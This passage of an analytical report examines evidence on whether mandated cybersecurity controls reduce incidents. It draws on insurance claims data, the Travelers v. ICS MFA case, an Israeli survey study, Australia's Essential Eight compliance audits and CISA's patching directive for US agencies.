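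Gaps in coverage can reconcile the two sets of findings. Suppose a firm has 200 accounts, and attackers have a 1% chance of taking over any given account in a year. The chance that they take over at least one is 87%. If MFA cuts the risk by 99% and covers every account, that chance falls to 2%. If MFA covers only 180 accounts, the chance is 20% when attackers still spread their efforts evenly across all 200. If they shift all their efforts to the 20 unprotected accounts, the chance is 88%, about the same as without MFA.

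Many firms do not know how large the gaps in their MFA coverage are. In Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), Chuck Norton, a security adviser at the insurer, says that every client understands that MFA is required, but few can say with confidence what share of their privileged accounts use it. How MFA is set up also matters. NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* (2026), a note from a group of forensics companies and law enforcement partners, warns that attackers routinely get past MFA that relies on text messages or leaves older login methods switched on.

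Other explanations are possible. Woods and Seymour suggest that a large broker's clients may face more capable attackers than the average account holder does. MFA also doesn't stop an intruder who exploits a software flaw without logging in.

Wrong answers on questionnaires could explain much of the rest. Suppose 10% of firms without MFA have an event, properly implemented MFA cuts this to 2.5%, and 60% of the firms answering "yes" do not really have it in place. The "yes" group's event rate would then be 7%, giving a signal strength of about 1.4, as weak as MFA's in 2023, even though properly implemented MFA stops three-quarters of events in this example.

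If that is what happened, 1.44 is a fair estimate of the protection that a "yes" on a form indicates, though a poor estimate of what MFA can do. A rule enforced by self-attestation mostly produces "yes" answers, so the lower figure is the relevant one for predicting the rule's effect.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

In a 2022 lawsuit, the insurer Travelers alleged that International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, had misrepresented its use of MFA when it applied for cyber cover. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that ICS's chief executive and the person responsible for its network security signed a statement that the company used MFA for administrator or other privileged access. The policy began in April, and ransomware hit the company in May. Travelers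 said its investigators then found MFA only on the firewall.

In an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, attackers got in with an ICS administrator's username and password. ICS told Travelers about that attack when applying for insurance and said it had since improved its security.

In July, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy, which the law firm Reed Smith (2022) puts at $1 million. The two sides settled within weeks. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that they agreed the policy was void from the start and Travelers owed nothing, and that they asked the court to dismiss the case. The court therefore never ruled on whether the statement was false, or whether ICS lied or misunderstood the question. A manager who knows that the firm "has MFA" could easily tick the box without realising that MFA protects only one device.

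Travelers discovered the gap because it had a claim to investigate. An insurer that checks answers only after an incident doesn't find out about customers who answer wrongly but have no incident. The threat of losing cover may make some applicants more careful, but it won't help those who sincerely believe their answers. Checking a random sample of applicants before their policies start would catch wrong answers whether or not the applicant believed them, and show how common they are.

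### How fully firms deploy a control

By 2025 most of Marsh's clients had the main controls, so having one no longer set a firm much apart from the others. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that 91% used endpoint detection and response (EDR) in 2025, up from 82% in 2023. EDR is software that watches computers for signs of an intruder. MFA adoption was between 90% and 100%. The share of firms with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%.

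Marsh therefore looked at how fully firms had deployed each control. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gives three results:

- Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with EDR went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If the steps compound, going from a quarter of machines to all of them would mean 27% fewer breaches.
- Firms whose MFA resists phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker MFA.
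- Firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident.

The full study also found that the benefit of security tools depended on how firms set them up, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). EDR worked better when firms let it block suspicious activity, and automated patching worked better than manual patching. Realistic, up-to-date training mattered more than frequent training.

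These findings are more useful for writing a rule than the yes-or-no results of 2023, because they describe what an inspector could measure. But the effects are small, and the result for rehearsals is a reason to be careful with the other two. A rehearsal does not stop anyone from breaking in. Marsh thinks it brings secondary benefits, such as prompting firms to fix weaknesses, and it may also help a firm contain an attack before it becomes serious. But it may equally be a sign of good management, which would reduce incidents anyway. If good management can explain the 13% difference for rehearsals, it can also explain the 9% and 10% differences in the other two findings.

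Marsh has also changed its published ranking. The original release ranked response planning fourth and didn't list hardening among the controls above it. The version now on the company's website ranks hardening first and response planning fifth. The change looks like the correction of an omission, but outsiders can't check this because the underlying data are private.

Greater adoption has not brought fewer claims overall. If the 2023 signal for patching critical flaws were entirely causal, and if the 2025 figure also refers to a seven-day target, raising adoption from 53% to 89% should have cut events by about 16%. Ransomware claims per policy at another insurer, At-Bay, rose by 19% over the same two years. The comparison is rough, since the two companies have different customers and attackers may have become more active. Still, it is hard to believe that so many firms began patching critical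 flaws within a week, because a firm can easily set a target without meeting it.

Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that more tools and spending are not making businesses safer, since incidents are twice as likely as five years ago. The increase alone does not show this, because incidents might have risen even more without the spending. In the claims report itself, Coalition attributes part of a 19% fall in the average loss to stronger security practices, so it evidently thinks some of the effort works.

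### What claims from 2025 and 2026 add

More recent claims data cover how attackers get in much more fully than which controls stop them. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 100,000 policy years of claims. In 2025, 73% of its ransomware cases with a known entry point began at a virtual private network (VPN), the gateway through which staff connect from outside, and none began with an email. One criminal group, Akira, accounted for more than 40% of ransomware claims, mainly by attacking one manufacturer's devices.

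At-Bay also reports that 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product, and that the only ones to avoid full encryption of their files also had people monitoring the product around the clock. The 60% figure doesn't show whether EDR helps unless we also know what share of all customers had such a product. If 91% had one, as among Marsh's clients, firms with EDR were 85% less likely to become victims than firms without it. If 60% had one, EDR made no difference, and if 40% had one, firms with EDR were more than twice as likely to become victims.

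The finding about monitoring is more persuasive because it compares victims with each other, and because an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. NetDiligence's group also says attackers increasingly disable EDR early in an attack, which a person watching might notice. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) had already named managed monitoring as the most effective control against ransomware. But At-Bay markets itself as a provider of both insurance and security, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also does not say how many victims escaped full encryption.

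Other sources give a very different picture of how ransomware starts. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, attributes half of incidents to malicious email or phishing. Both accounts could be right if they record different steps of the same attack. Criminals may trick an employee into giving up a password and use it at the VPN weeks later, so that one source records a phishing attack and the other a VPN attack. Resilience's extortion cases support this explanation. The company repeatedly found that password-stealing software had already been in the client's systems, often after somebody clicked on a fake update. Differences between the companies' customers could also explain part of the gap.

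Resilience's figures also show how quickly the share of incidents that a list addresses can change. Its clients are mostly large, with average revenue of about $2 billion. In the first half of 2024, 81.5% of their losses came from incidents at suppliers and 17.7% from social engineering, where someone deceives an employee. Two years later, supplier incidents caused 2.3% of losses and social engineering 85.3%. Known software flaws caused 7% of losses, so perfect patching would have prevented very little. None of the losses came from misuse of AI agents or from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads.

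A few cases can cause such swings. Only 3.4% of Resilience's claims in the first half of 2026 involved any loss, and extortion made up 5.8% of claims but 73% of losses. A government that revised its list of controls after every such report would be reacting to bad luck at a few companies. It would probably do better to average the data over several years and several insurers.

### Six simple controls in Israel

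Israel has gathered better data than insurers have. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023), used an official survey of private firms with more than ten employees outside finance, health, education and agriculture. The government required firms to respond, and 2,020 of the 2,500 it selected did. Woods and Seymour quote the main result as a fall in victimisation from 80% to 42% when firms adopt six easy controls: strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, supported software and encryption.

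The researchers did not observe that fall in the survey data. Firms with all six controls had an incident rate about 10 percentage points higher than other firms, after adjustment for size, industry and use of online services. The researchers attribute this to timing, since firms often improve their security after an attack and the survey did not record when they adopted each control.

Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) document this effect in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*. They compared 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar firms that had not. In 2018 the two groups had almost the same range of security products, covering on average about 1.5 of five basic functions. By 2022 the victims covered 2.4 and the others 1.9. Someone who surveyed these firms only in 2022 would have found the victims better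 equipped and might have concluded that security products attract criminals. The similarity of the two groups in 2018 also gives no sign that owning more kinds of product kept firms safe, although the sample is small and the database does not show whether firms used the products properly.

To get around the timing problem, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable. This is something that makes firms more likely to adopt controls but has no other connection with incidents. They chose a 2017 government directive on cyber defence, of which 993 firms in the survey were aware. Of these, 384 said they had fully implemented it. The calculation resembles the one for the hypothetical trial described earlier:

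1. After adjustment, firms that had implemented the directive were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six controls.
2. They were about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident.
3. If the controls explain the whole of that difference, having all six reduces the chance of an incident by 5.8 ÷ 0.154, or about 38 points.

The researchers then applied the 38-point reduction to the riskiest kind of firm in their model, a large company with high revenue, cloud services and online sales. Its predicted chance of an incident fell from 80% to 42%. Across the whole sample, 46% of firms had an incident, so the 80% and 42% figures apply to an unusual group.

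The estimate is also imprecise, with a p-value of 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. The study counted any attack that a firm had to handle, including failed attempts, as an incident, and only about a tenth of affected firms reported harm. It therefore provides little evidence about serious breaches.

The third step is the most doubtful. The researchers treat a firm's choice to implement the directive as a sign of vigilance, and they think it reasonable to assume that vigilance affects incidents only through the controls. But vigilant firms may also train their staff better, watch their networks more closely and choose safer suppliers. The insurance studies have the same problem with selection effects.

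One comparison in the paper fits that worry. Among firms with all six controls, 47% of those that had implemented the directive had an incident, against 65% of those that had not. The researchers plausibly attribute the gap to firms that adopted the controls only after an attack, but the gap would also appear if vigilance helped in ways that the six controls don't capture. They argue that their estimate is probably too low because some firms may have implemented the directive in response to an incident. That would lower the estimate, but a separate benefit from vigilance would raise it, and the survey doesn't show which effect is larger.

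The study is still better evidence than a simple comparison of firms with and without controls, because it uses a broad national sample and tries to address reverse causation. It supports the claim that basic controls reduce incidents, but its 38-point figure should carry very little weight.

### Does the evidence count against mandates?

Woods and Seymour collected 128 results from 18 studies, 11 by industry and 7 by academics. An organisation's attack surface, everything an attacker can reach and try to misuse, was the best predictor of incidents. Patch cadence, or how quickly an organisation installs security updates, came second.

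The ranking is less solid than it looks. "Attack surface" covers Marsh McLennan's question about configuration tools, counts of open network ports, and company size, which a government can't order companies to reduce. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The two studies that ranked patching second both had Marsh as a partner, so they probably share many of the same insurance claims. Researchers also study what they can see from outside a company, and open ports and missing updates are easy to see.

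The evidence that these controls reduce incidents is stronger than the evidence for how they rank. Coalition, for example, found that policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. There is also an obvious mechanism, since attackers can't exploit a service that is switched off or a flaw that the firm has fixed.

Woods and Seymour's conclusion against mandates follows from this evidence only if they also assume that a mandate gets firms to have a control but not to run it well. They prefer governments to help firms run their systems better, for instance by publishing information about which flaws need attention first.

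No correlational study of adoption can establish that assumption. In their closing section, Woods and Seymour say they found no evidence to support mandating specific controls, which is fair. In the abstract, they go further and say that mandates are unlikely to reduce risk. That claim would require evidence that mandates fail.

A rule can also specify coverage and speed, which the studies found important. It can require MFA on every administrator account and every remote login, EDR on every laptop, or updates within a set number of days. Cyber Essentials already has a 14-day deadline for updates. If coverage and speed predict incidents better than simply having a control does, that is a reason to require them.

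Woods and Seymour anticipate part of this reply. They point out that attackers never exploit about 95% of known flaws, so a deadline for fixing all of them would waste effort, and that the usual severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers will exploit. Marsh's 2025 study supports the point about scores. But a standard can limit the deadline to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, using the US government's list of them.

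Enforcement is the harder problem for the reply. A firm can claim full coverage as easily as it can claim to have a control, and the jump in patching targets among Marsh's clients shows how quickly such claims can change. Prompt patching may also work less well when firms are forced to do it. Firms that chose a seven-day target usually had staff who could test an update and fix any problems it caused. A firm without such staff may break its own systems or quietly exempt the ones that are hard to patch.

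Insurance itself provides the best evidence for Woods and Seymour's argument, although they don't use it this way. As ransomware spread after 2019, insurers made a set of controls a minimum condition of cover, which is close to a private mandate. MFA became nearly universal, its signal in the 2023 data was weak, and claims did not fall. This is roughly what we would expect from their argument when firms meet a requirement by filling in a questionnaire. The evidence doesn't show what would happen if somebody inspected the firms.

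Their preferred alternative has no better support. They suggest that public catalogues of flaws may partly explain why patching predicts incidents so well, but none of the 18 studies compares firms before and after such a catalogue appeared. They also accept in their conclusion that governments might use mandates to push firms towards secure processes and outcomes. Their real objection is to rules that only name a product or control, which is a much narrower and more defensible claim than the abstract suggests.

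Both reviewers have ties to Coalition, an insurer. CSIS's profile *Sezaneh Seymour* describes Seymour as Coalition's vice president and head of regulatory risk and policy, and Coalition's blog shows that Seymour had joined by August 2023, when the journal received the paper. Lawfare's profile *Daniel Woods* lists Woods as a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh and a security researcher at Coalition, but gives no start date. The paper declares no potential conflict of interest, although Coalition's claims report is one of the 18 studies.

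They say their findings are more credible because the steps that did best are hard to sell. That argument is weaker for Coalition, which promotes insurance combined with real-time alerts about customers' risks. Such an insurer might welcome the emphasis on attack surface and patching. It is harder to guess whether the argument against mandates serves its interests, because compulsory controls might reduce its claims but would also leave it less room to set its own conditions.

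## Australia's Essential Eight

Australia has required its own federal bodies to implement a short list of security controls since 2013, and it counts how many comply. The list grew from four controls to eight in July 2022. Insurance data can't show what happens under a government requirement like this.

### Eight strategies and four levels

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency, recommends 37 strategies against cyber incidents and calls the most effective ones the Essential Eight. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) describes them:

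- Patch applications: install security updates promptly, especially for programs that handle material from the internet.
- Patch operating systems: do the same for the software that runs each computer.
- MFA: require it for logins.
- Restrict administrative privileges: keep down the number of people who can change important settings or bypass security.
- Application control: let only approved programs run.
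- Restrict Microsoft Office macros: have someone other than the author check these small programs, which run inside documents, before anyone uses them.
- User application hardening: remove or limit features that attackers can misuse.
- Regular backups: keep copies of systems and data for recovery after an incident.

Backups don't stop anyone from breaking in, so a study that only counts break-ins would miss their benefit.

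ASD grades each strategy from Maturity Level 0 to Maturity Level 3, with higher levels meant to stop more capable attackers. An organisation's overall level is that of its weakest strategy, so an organisation at Level 3 in seven strategies and Level 1 in the eighth is at Level 1 overall. An organisation that can't implement a control may use a compensating control, which is a substitute that gives equivalent protection.

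### The 85% claim

In the early 2010s ASD, then called the Defence Signals Directorate, said that four of these strategies would have stopped at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it responded to. The "Top Four" were application control, patching applications, patching operating systems, and restricting administrative privileges. The government made them compulsory for core federal bodies in 2013.

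The 85% figure is an estimate of what would have happened in the agency's own cases if the victims had implemented all four strategies properly. Like the GCHQ review behind Britain's five controls, it is a judgement rather than a measured fall in intrusions. According to ASD's *Mapping between the Essential Eight maturity model and the ISM* (2025), the later maturity model has a similar basis in threat intelligence, incident response, penetration testing and experience of helping organisations implement the controls.

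An agency can only review the intrusions it hears about. FST Media reports that in one year ASD responded to 427 incidents at federal bodies. The victims had reported 65% of them, and ASD learned of the rest from its own investigations, foreign partners and other third parties. The most skilled intruders are probably the best at staying hidden and the hardest for four basic controls to stop, so the Top Four may well stop less than 85% of all intrusions.

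The 85% combines two terms from the formula for the fall in incidents, the share addressed and efficacy. It leaves out the share moved, the term we can learn most about from Australia's experience.

### Three years of Maturity Level 2

Since 1 July 2022, Australia's non-corporate Commonwealth entities, the roughly 100 departments and agencies at the core of the federal government, have had to reach Level 2 in all eight strategies. According to iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight*, the government decided to require all eight after years of poor compliance with the Top Four.

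ASD surveys these bodies every year. It also encourages government corporations and companies to take part, but does not require them to. The table shows the share of all respondents at Level 2 or higher, counting compensating controls. Each survey reports the position at 30 June, so the 2022 figures are from just before the mandate.

| Strategy | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
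| Patch applications | 42% | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Patch operating systems | 47% | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| MFA | 44% | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restrict administrative privileges | 35% | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Application control | 52% | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restrict Office macros | 44% | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| User application hardening | 34% | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Regular backups | 55% | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| All eight | 19% | 25% | 15% | 22% |

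ASD's 22% figure covers all 180 respondents in 2025, but the mandate applied to only 101 of them, so the rate among those 101 could be higher. About 40 respondents reached Level 2. Even if the mandate applied to all of them, at least 60% of the bodies it covered had not met a requirement that was three years old.

The rule brought fewer than 40% of the bound bodies into full compliance by 2025, since at most 40% had fully complied and some of those would have done so anyway. If the rule caused the whole first-year rise in full compliance, from 19% to 25%, and full compliance stops 85% of intrusions, the rule cut intrusions by about 5% (0.06 × 0.85).

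That calculation leaves out partial progress, which is a serious flaw. The share of bodies at Level 2 for macros rose from 44% to 81% in three years, and a body that fixed its macros but not its MFA is surely safer than before. But the mandate may not have caused all of that increase, because Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet by default in 2022.

Bodies that are good at one control tend to be good at the others, probably because of money, staff and management. If success in each strategy were independent of success in the others, multiplying the eight rates for 2025 would give an overall compliance rate of 0.7%, or about one body out of 180. About 40 actually complied. This is the same selection problem as in the insurance studies, here among organisations that mostly share the same rules and adviser.

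ASD already has the data to publish separate figures for bodies bound by the mandate and those that are not, which would allow a much better estimate of the mandate's effect. If both groups improved equally after July 2022, the rule probably added little. The comparison would still be imperfect. The bound bodies knew the rule was coming, so some may have started work early, and unbound bodies may have followed their example.

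### The higher bar of November 2023

In November 2023, ASD tightened the requirements for several strategies, so bodies that had not yet met the new requirements would drop a level even if their security had not worsened. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) says this "may account for" the fall from 25% to 15% in 2024. A year later, ASD called the change the main reason that attainment was still below its 2023 level.

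MFA is the clearest example. The old rules did not specify which proofs of identity counted, so some bodies used security questions, biometrics or "trusted signals" as one of them. The new rules require something the user has as well as something the user knows, and the method must resist phishing. The share of bodies at Level 2 for MFA fell from 54% to 23%, then recovered to 34% in 2025. A body that kept the old kind of MFA was as well protected as before the change, but it no longer met the standard.

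Application control fell from 57% to 36% after ASD began to require yearly reviews of the rules about which programs may run, and moved Microsoft's recommended list of programs to block from Level 3 to Level 2. Backups fell from 70% to 59% after ASD told bodies to consider how critical all their data was to their business, instead of backing up only what they thought "important".

The pattern across strategies mostly supports ASD's explanation. The two largest falls were in MFA and application control, where ASD had clearly made the requirements stricter, while attainment for macros and both kinds of patching rose slightly. A general decline in security would probably have affected all eight. The rise in patching is slightly puzzling because ASD had changed those timeframes too, but perhaps most bodies that met the old deadlines could also meet the new ones. Rescoring the 2024 answers under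 the old rules, as far as the questions allow, would show how much of the fall was due to the change.

Attainment figures from before and after November 2023 are therefore not comparable, and the 22% in 2025 may well represent better security than the 25% in 2023. ASD did not change the model in 2024–25, so the rise from 15% to 22% is probably real progress. At seven percentage points a year, full compliance would take another 11 years.

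ASD had good reasons to tighten its requirements, since attackers had learned to get around weaker forms of MFA. But frequent changes make it harder to tell whether a mandate is working, and can make improving organisations look worse. Publishing each year's results under both the old and new rules would solve most of this problem.

### Old systems and substitute controls

Old technology is one of the main reasons bodies give for falling short. Nobody can patch a product once its manufacturer stops issuing security updates, and some old systems can't support modern logins. According to ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2023* (2023), 76% of bodies used such legacy systems in 2023, and 69% of those bodies said the systems had limited their ability to implement the Essential Eight. The share of all bodies reporting this problem was 52% in 2023, 71% in 2024 and 59% in 2025.

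The 2024 jump coincided with the stricter rules, and some systems that could meet the old requirements may not have been able to meet the new ones. The survey also relies on each body's own explanation, and old systems are a convenient excuse. In 2024 bodies most often said they had kept old systems because replacing them had not been a priority, which is a management problem rather than a technical one. In 2025 the main reasons were a lack of dedicated money and of any workable replacement, which a mandate alone does not fix.

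Compensating controls are meant for such cases. In 2023, 25% of bodies reached Level 2 if compensating controls are counted, and 17% if they are not. About a third of the bodies that counted as compliant therefore depended on substitutes, and somebody has to judge whether each substitute is equivalent to the control it replaces.

A 2026 audit of the Department of Parliamentary Services illustrates the risk. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that the department relied on compensating controls that did not adequately cover all its systems. For seven of the eight strategies, its measures for managing the gap did not adequately address the risk. The department had a prominent cyber incident in 2019, so it almost certainly knew of the danger. A rule needs some flexibility for systems that can't comply, but each exception gives a body another way to overrate itself.

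### How 92% and 22% can both be true

Core federal bodies look much better in their annual self-assessments against the Protective Security Policy Framework, the set of rules that includes the Essential Eight mandate. For 2024–25 the Department of Home Affairs, which runs the framework, reported that 92% of them were rated "Effective" overall and the other 8% "Moderate". ASD's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* presents this 92% alongside the 22% at Level 2.

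The two figures measure different things. Protective security covers governance, staff vetting and physical security as well as computers. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reports that 58% of bodies named insiders among their main security risks, and the Essential Eight does relatively little about a trusted employee who copies files. A body can do well in protective security overall and still have weak MFA. On ASD's scale, the lowest-rated strategy determines the overall level, however strong the others are.

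They also cover different groups. The Department of Home Affairs' *Reporting* counts 100 core bodies that submitted assessments, whereas ASD's 180 respondents include many corporations and companies outside the mandate.

However, the difference in groups can explain only part of the gap. For technology security alone, which includes cyber security, 79% of bodies reported effective compliance. No more than about 40 of the core bodies had reached Level 2, the mandatory level of the Essential Eight, so nearly 40 other core bodies, at a minimum, must have rated their technology security effective without reaching it. A body can evidently report effective compliance without meeting every requirement.

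The results were much closer when the two assessments covered similar things. For 2021–22, 25% of core bodies said they had fully implemented the framework's policy on cyber threats, which then required only the Top Four, while ASD found 19% of its respondents at Level 2 in all eight. The 2024–25 protective security report was the first to use a new compliance-based rating model. A minister who sees only the 92% figure could easily conclude that the Essential Eight mandate has worked.

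### Eight of fifteen claims held up

Both percentages come from bodies' reports about themselves. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has tested some of these reports, mostly in the years when only the Top Four were compulsory.

| Audit year | What the bodies claimed | Bodies making a claim | Claims that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Compliance with the Top Four | 4 | 2 |
| 2016–17 | Compliance with some or all of the Top Four | 3 | 1 |
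| 2017–18 | A stated level of compliance with the Top Four | 3 | 2 |
| 2020–21 | Full implementation of at least one of the Top Four | 3 | 1 |
| 2021–22 | The required maturity level | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 15 | 8 |

iTnews' *AFP falls short of cyber security audit* reports that in the earliest of these audits, the Australian Federal Police and the industry department wrongly claimed to comply. A year later, ANAO found that the tax office and the immigration department had each claimed to have implemented three of the four strategies, when the tax office had implemented two and the immigration department one. ANAO's *Cyber Resilience*, the 2017–18 audit, warned that shortcomings in the maturity model could lead government bodies to overstate their compliance by accident.

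The 2020–21 audit found that the Attorney-General's Department, which ran the protective security rules at the time, had claimed to patch its operating systems fully but had not done so. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet was wrong about its restrictions on administrative privileges. Only the Future Fund, which manages the government's investments, had assessed itself accurately. None of the seven bodies whose controls ANAO examined had fully implemented the Top Four, which had been compulsory for about eight years. If the department that writes the guidance can misjudge its own patching, confusion or incomplete records probably explain many wrong answers better than dishonesty does.

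ANAO's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (2022), quoted in HR Career's *Cyber immaturity revealed*, found that only 2 of 19 bodies claimed to have reached the required level in 2021–22, and that both could support the claim with evidence. iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* describes an earlier review of 18 agencies' assessments for 2019–20, in which 17 agencies either admitted to being below the required level or wrongly claimed to have reached it.

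Eight out of fifteen is about half, but it would be wrong to halve the 22% and treat the result as the true rate. The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 79%, and ANAO chose which bodies to examine. The claims also differed from audit to audit, and all of them predate the Level 2 mandate. Finally, ASD works out each body's level from its answers about individual controls, which leaves less room for optimism than asking a body to grade itself.

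In 2018–19, 72% of core bodies reported that they had not fully implemented the cyber policy. By contrast, hardly any applicants fail the basic Cyber Essentials certification, and nearly all of Marsh's clients report having MFA. A British firm that fails may lose a contract, and an American firm without MFA may lose its insurance. An Australian agency that admitted failure risked very little, because the government did not publish individual results and ANAO found the arrangements for holding agencies accountable too weak. When ANAO recommended strengthening them, the three agencies responsible for cyber policy and support only "noted" the recommendation.

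Low stakes therefore probably made the answers more honest and the rule less effective. Penalties without inspections could give bodies a stronger reason to comply, but also a stronger reason to falsely claim that they do. St James's Place avoided this problem by requiring its partner firms to pass an outside test.

Inspections of federal government bodies are still rare. In 2024–25, ASD sent teams to assess the maturity of only seven high-priority bodies. Comparing the teams' findings with the same bodies' survey answers would be an easy way to estimate how reliable the 22% figure is, though assessing a random sample of bodies would be better.

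In 2020, ANAO saw "no evidence" that the first mandate had driven sufficient improvement since 2013 (Bushell-Embling, 2020, in *Best of 2020*). By 2022, this had become "little evidence", according to iStart's *Cybersecurity ‘baseline’ remains out of reach for govt agencies*. The rules may have led to some improvement, since both findings concern only whether it was sufficient, but nine years is a long time to implement four controls.

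### From the Essential Eight to ASD Essentials

ASD is now replacing the list. In iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, Chris Horlyck, ASD's head of cyber security resilience, gives two main reasons. The controls suit computers on an organisation's own premises better than cloud services, and changes to the requirements have made organisations appear less secure even though their security had not deteriorated.

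The Essential Eight's successor, ASD Essentials, came out in October 2026 and has separate chapters for office IT, industrial equipment and cloud services. Horlyck had suggested that a later chapter might cover AI agents, because they need their own identities and access rights and are exposed to prompt injection. For now, ASD offers a supplementary publication on AI. ASD says organisations must keep meeting their existing obligations until regulators change their rules, so the Level 2 mandate still stands.

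The new framework describes outcomes and leaves organisations more freedom in how to achieve them. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that it rates the maturity of different parts of an organisation separately, which should make partial progress easier to see than a single score based on the weakest strategy. But outcomes are harder to check than fixed controls. Federal bodies often misjudged whether they met four fairly specific controls, so they will probably find it even harder to judge outcomes. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, warned that the framework will only be as good as the people who carry it out. Australia has just over 400 registered government security assessors, and they mostly work for governments and large companies.

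### Incidents that ASD never hears about

These attainment figures do not show whether the controls reduced breaches. It is hard to check whether incidents fell as maturity rose, because most bodies do not report most of their incidents to ASD. In 2022, 51% of bodies said they reported at least half of the incidents they observed. That share fell to 42% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, then rose to 35% in 2025.

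Bodies only have to report incidents that are significant or that another rule requires them to report, so low reporting does not necessarily break the rules. ASD suggests that some bodies have many minor incidents that they don't have to report. An evaluation that relied on ASD's count would miss these incidents, along with any serious ones that bodies wrongly treated as minor or never noticed.

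ASD responded to 406 incidents that federal bodies reported in 2023–24 and 408 the year after. The actual number of incidents could have risen or fallen a lot between those years, because the count depends on the share that bodies report. If they reported half of their incidents in one year and a third in the next, 400 reports a year would mean 800 incidents in the first year and 1,200 in the second. Better monitoring would also raise the count, and the share of bodies with software that collects and analyses security alerts rose from 60% to 83% in the mandate's first year.

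ASD's own detections avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on what federal bodies choose to report. ASD warned these bodies of possible malicious activity 223 times in 2024–25, up from 143 the year before. The increase might reflect more attacks, but ASD also increased its targeted scans of Australian systems from 365 to 478.

ASD could do a much better study with the records it already holds. For each body, it has several years of survey answers, the results of its scans and records of the incidents it learned of. Bodies reached Level 2 at different times, so ASD could compare those that reached it early with those that reached it late, as St James's Place could with its partner firms. Incidents that ASD found itself would be the best measure, provided it searched both groups equally hard. With only about 40 bodies at Level 2, ASD would learn little about rare, serious breaches,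 but it might learn whether ordinary intrusions became less common. It could publish the result without naming any of the bodies.

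## Patching deadlines for United States federal agencies

In November 2021 the United States told its civilian federal agencies to fix specific software flaws by set dates, a much narrower requirement than the Essential Eight. Outsiders can often see whether an agency has fixed a flaw, so the results are easier to check than Australia's survey results.

### How a flaw gets a deadline

CISA's order, Binding Operational Directive 22-01, created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA's *BOD 22-01* sets three conditions for adding a flaw:

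- It has an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.
- There is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in the real world.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the software's maker.

CISA counts a failed attack as exploitation, but not a laboratory demonstration or a scan for a flaw, according to Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, a study for the security ratings company Bitsight. CISA gets its evidence from software makers, researchers, other governments and paid intelligence services. It says it updates the catalogue within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw.

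Attackers exploit few of the known flaws, so the catalogue spares agencies much unnecessary work. This is one reason *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* praises it, despite being sceptical of mandates.

The directive gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE identifier dated from before 2021. CISA could change these defaults when the danger was grave. Edwards found that, in practice, CISA moved to three weeks for most new entries in early 2022 and occasionally set a deadline of one week or six months. CISA did not explain how it chose between these deadlines, but flaws with a one-week deadline were nearly twice as likely as others to have been used in ransomware attacks.

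CISA grants no waivers. An agency that can't apply the remedy in time must take the machine off its network, although CISA accepts some forms of isolation as removal. This rule is stricter than Australia's system of compensating controls, but somebody still has to judge whether the isolation is good enough.

### How CISA checks

CISA scans agencies' internet-facing systems and sends them weekly reports. Agencies also run monitoring tools inside their networks, which feed a federal dashboard that automatically flags any flaw listed in the catalogue. These checks have a big advantage over a questionnaire, because an official who wrongly believes that the agency has patched everything can find out without waiting for an audit or a breach.

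CISA warns that an outside scan can't find a flaw that is visible only from within the network. The checks also cover only the addresses that CISA knows about, so even this scheme relies on self-attestation for its coverage. Under the rules that replaced the directive in 2026, agencies must confirm their list of exposed addresses and domain names every quarter, according to CISA (2026). A forgotten server may be missing from that list and is also unlikely to get updates.

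The directive also did not punish agencies for missing a deadline, as SecurityWeek points out. Anything it achieved came from legal duty, clear instructions and agencies knowing that CISA was monitoring them.

### Do agencies fix flaws faster?

CISA reported in 2023 that federal agencies fixed flaws in its catalogue nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. This is weak evidence that the deadlines sped up fixes, because organisations fix flaws faster when attackers are using them, even without a deadline.

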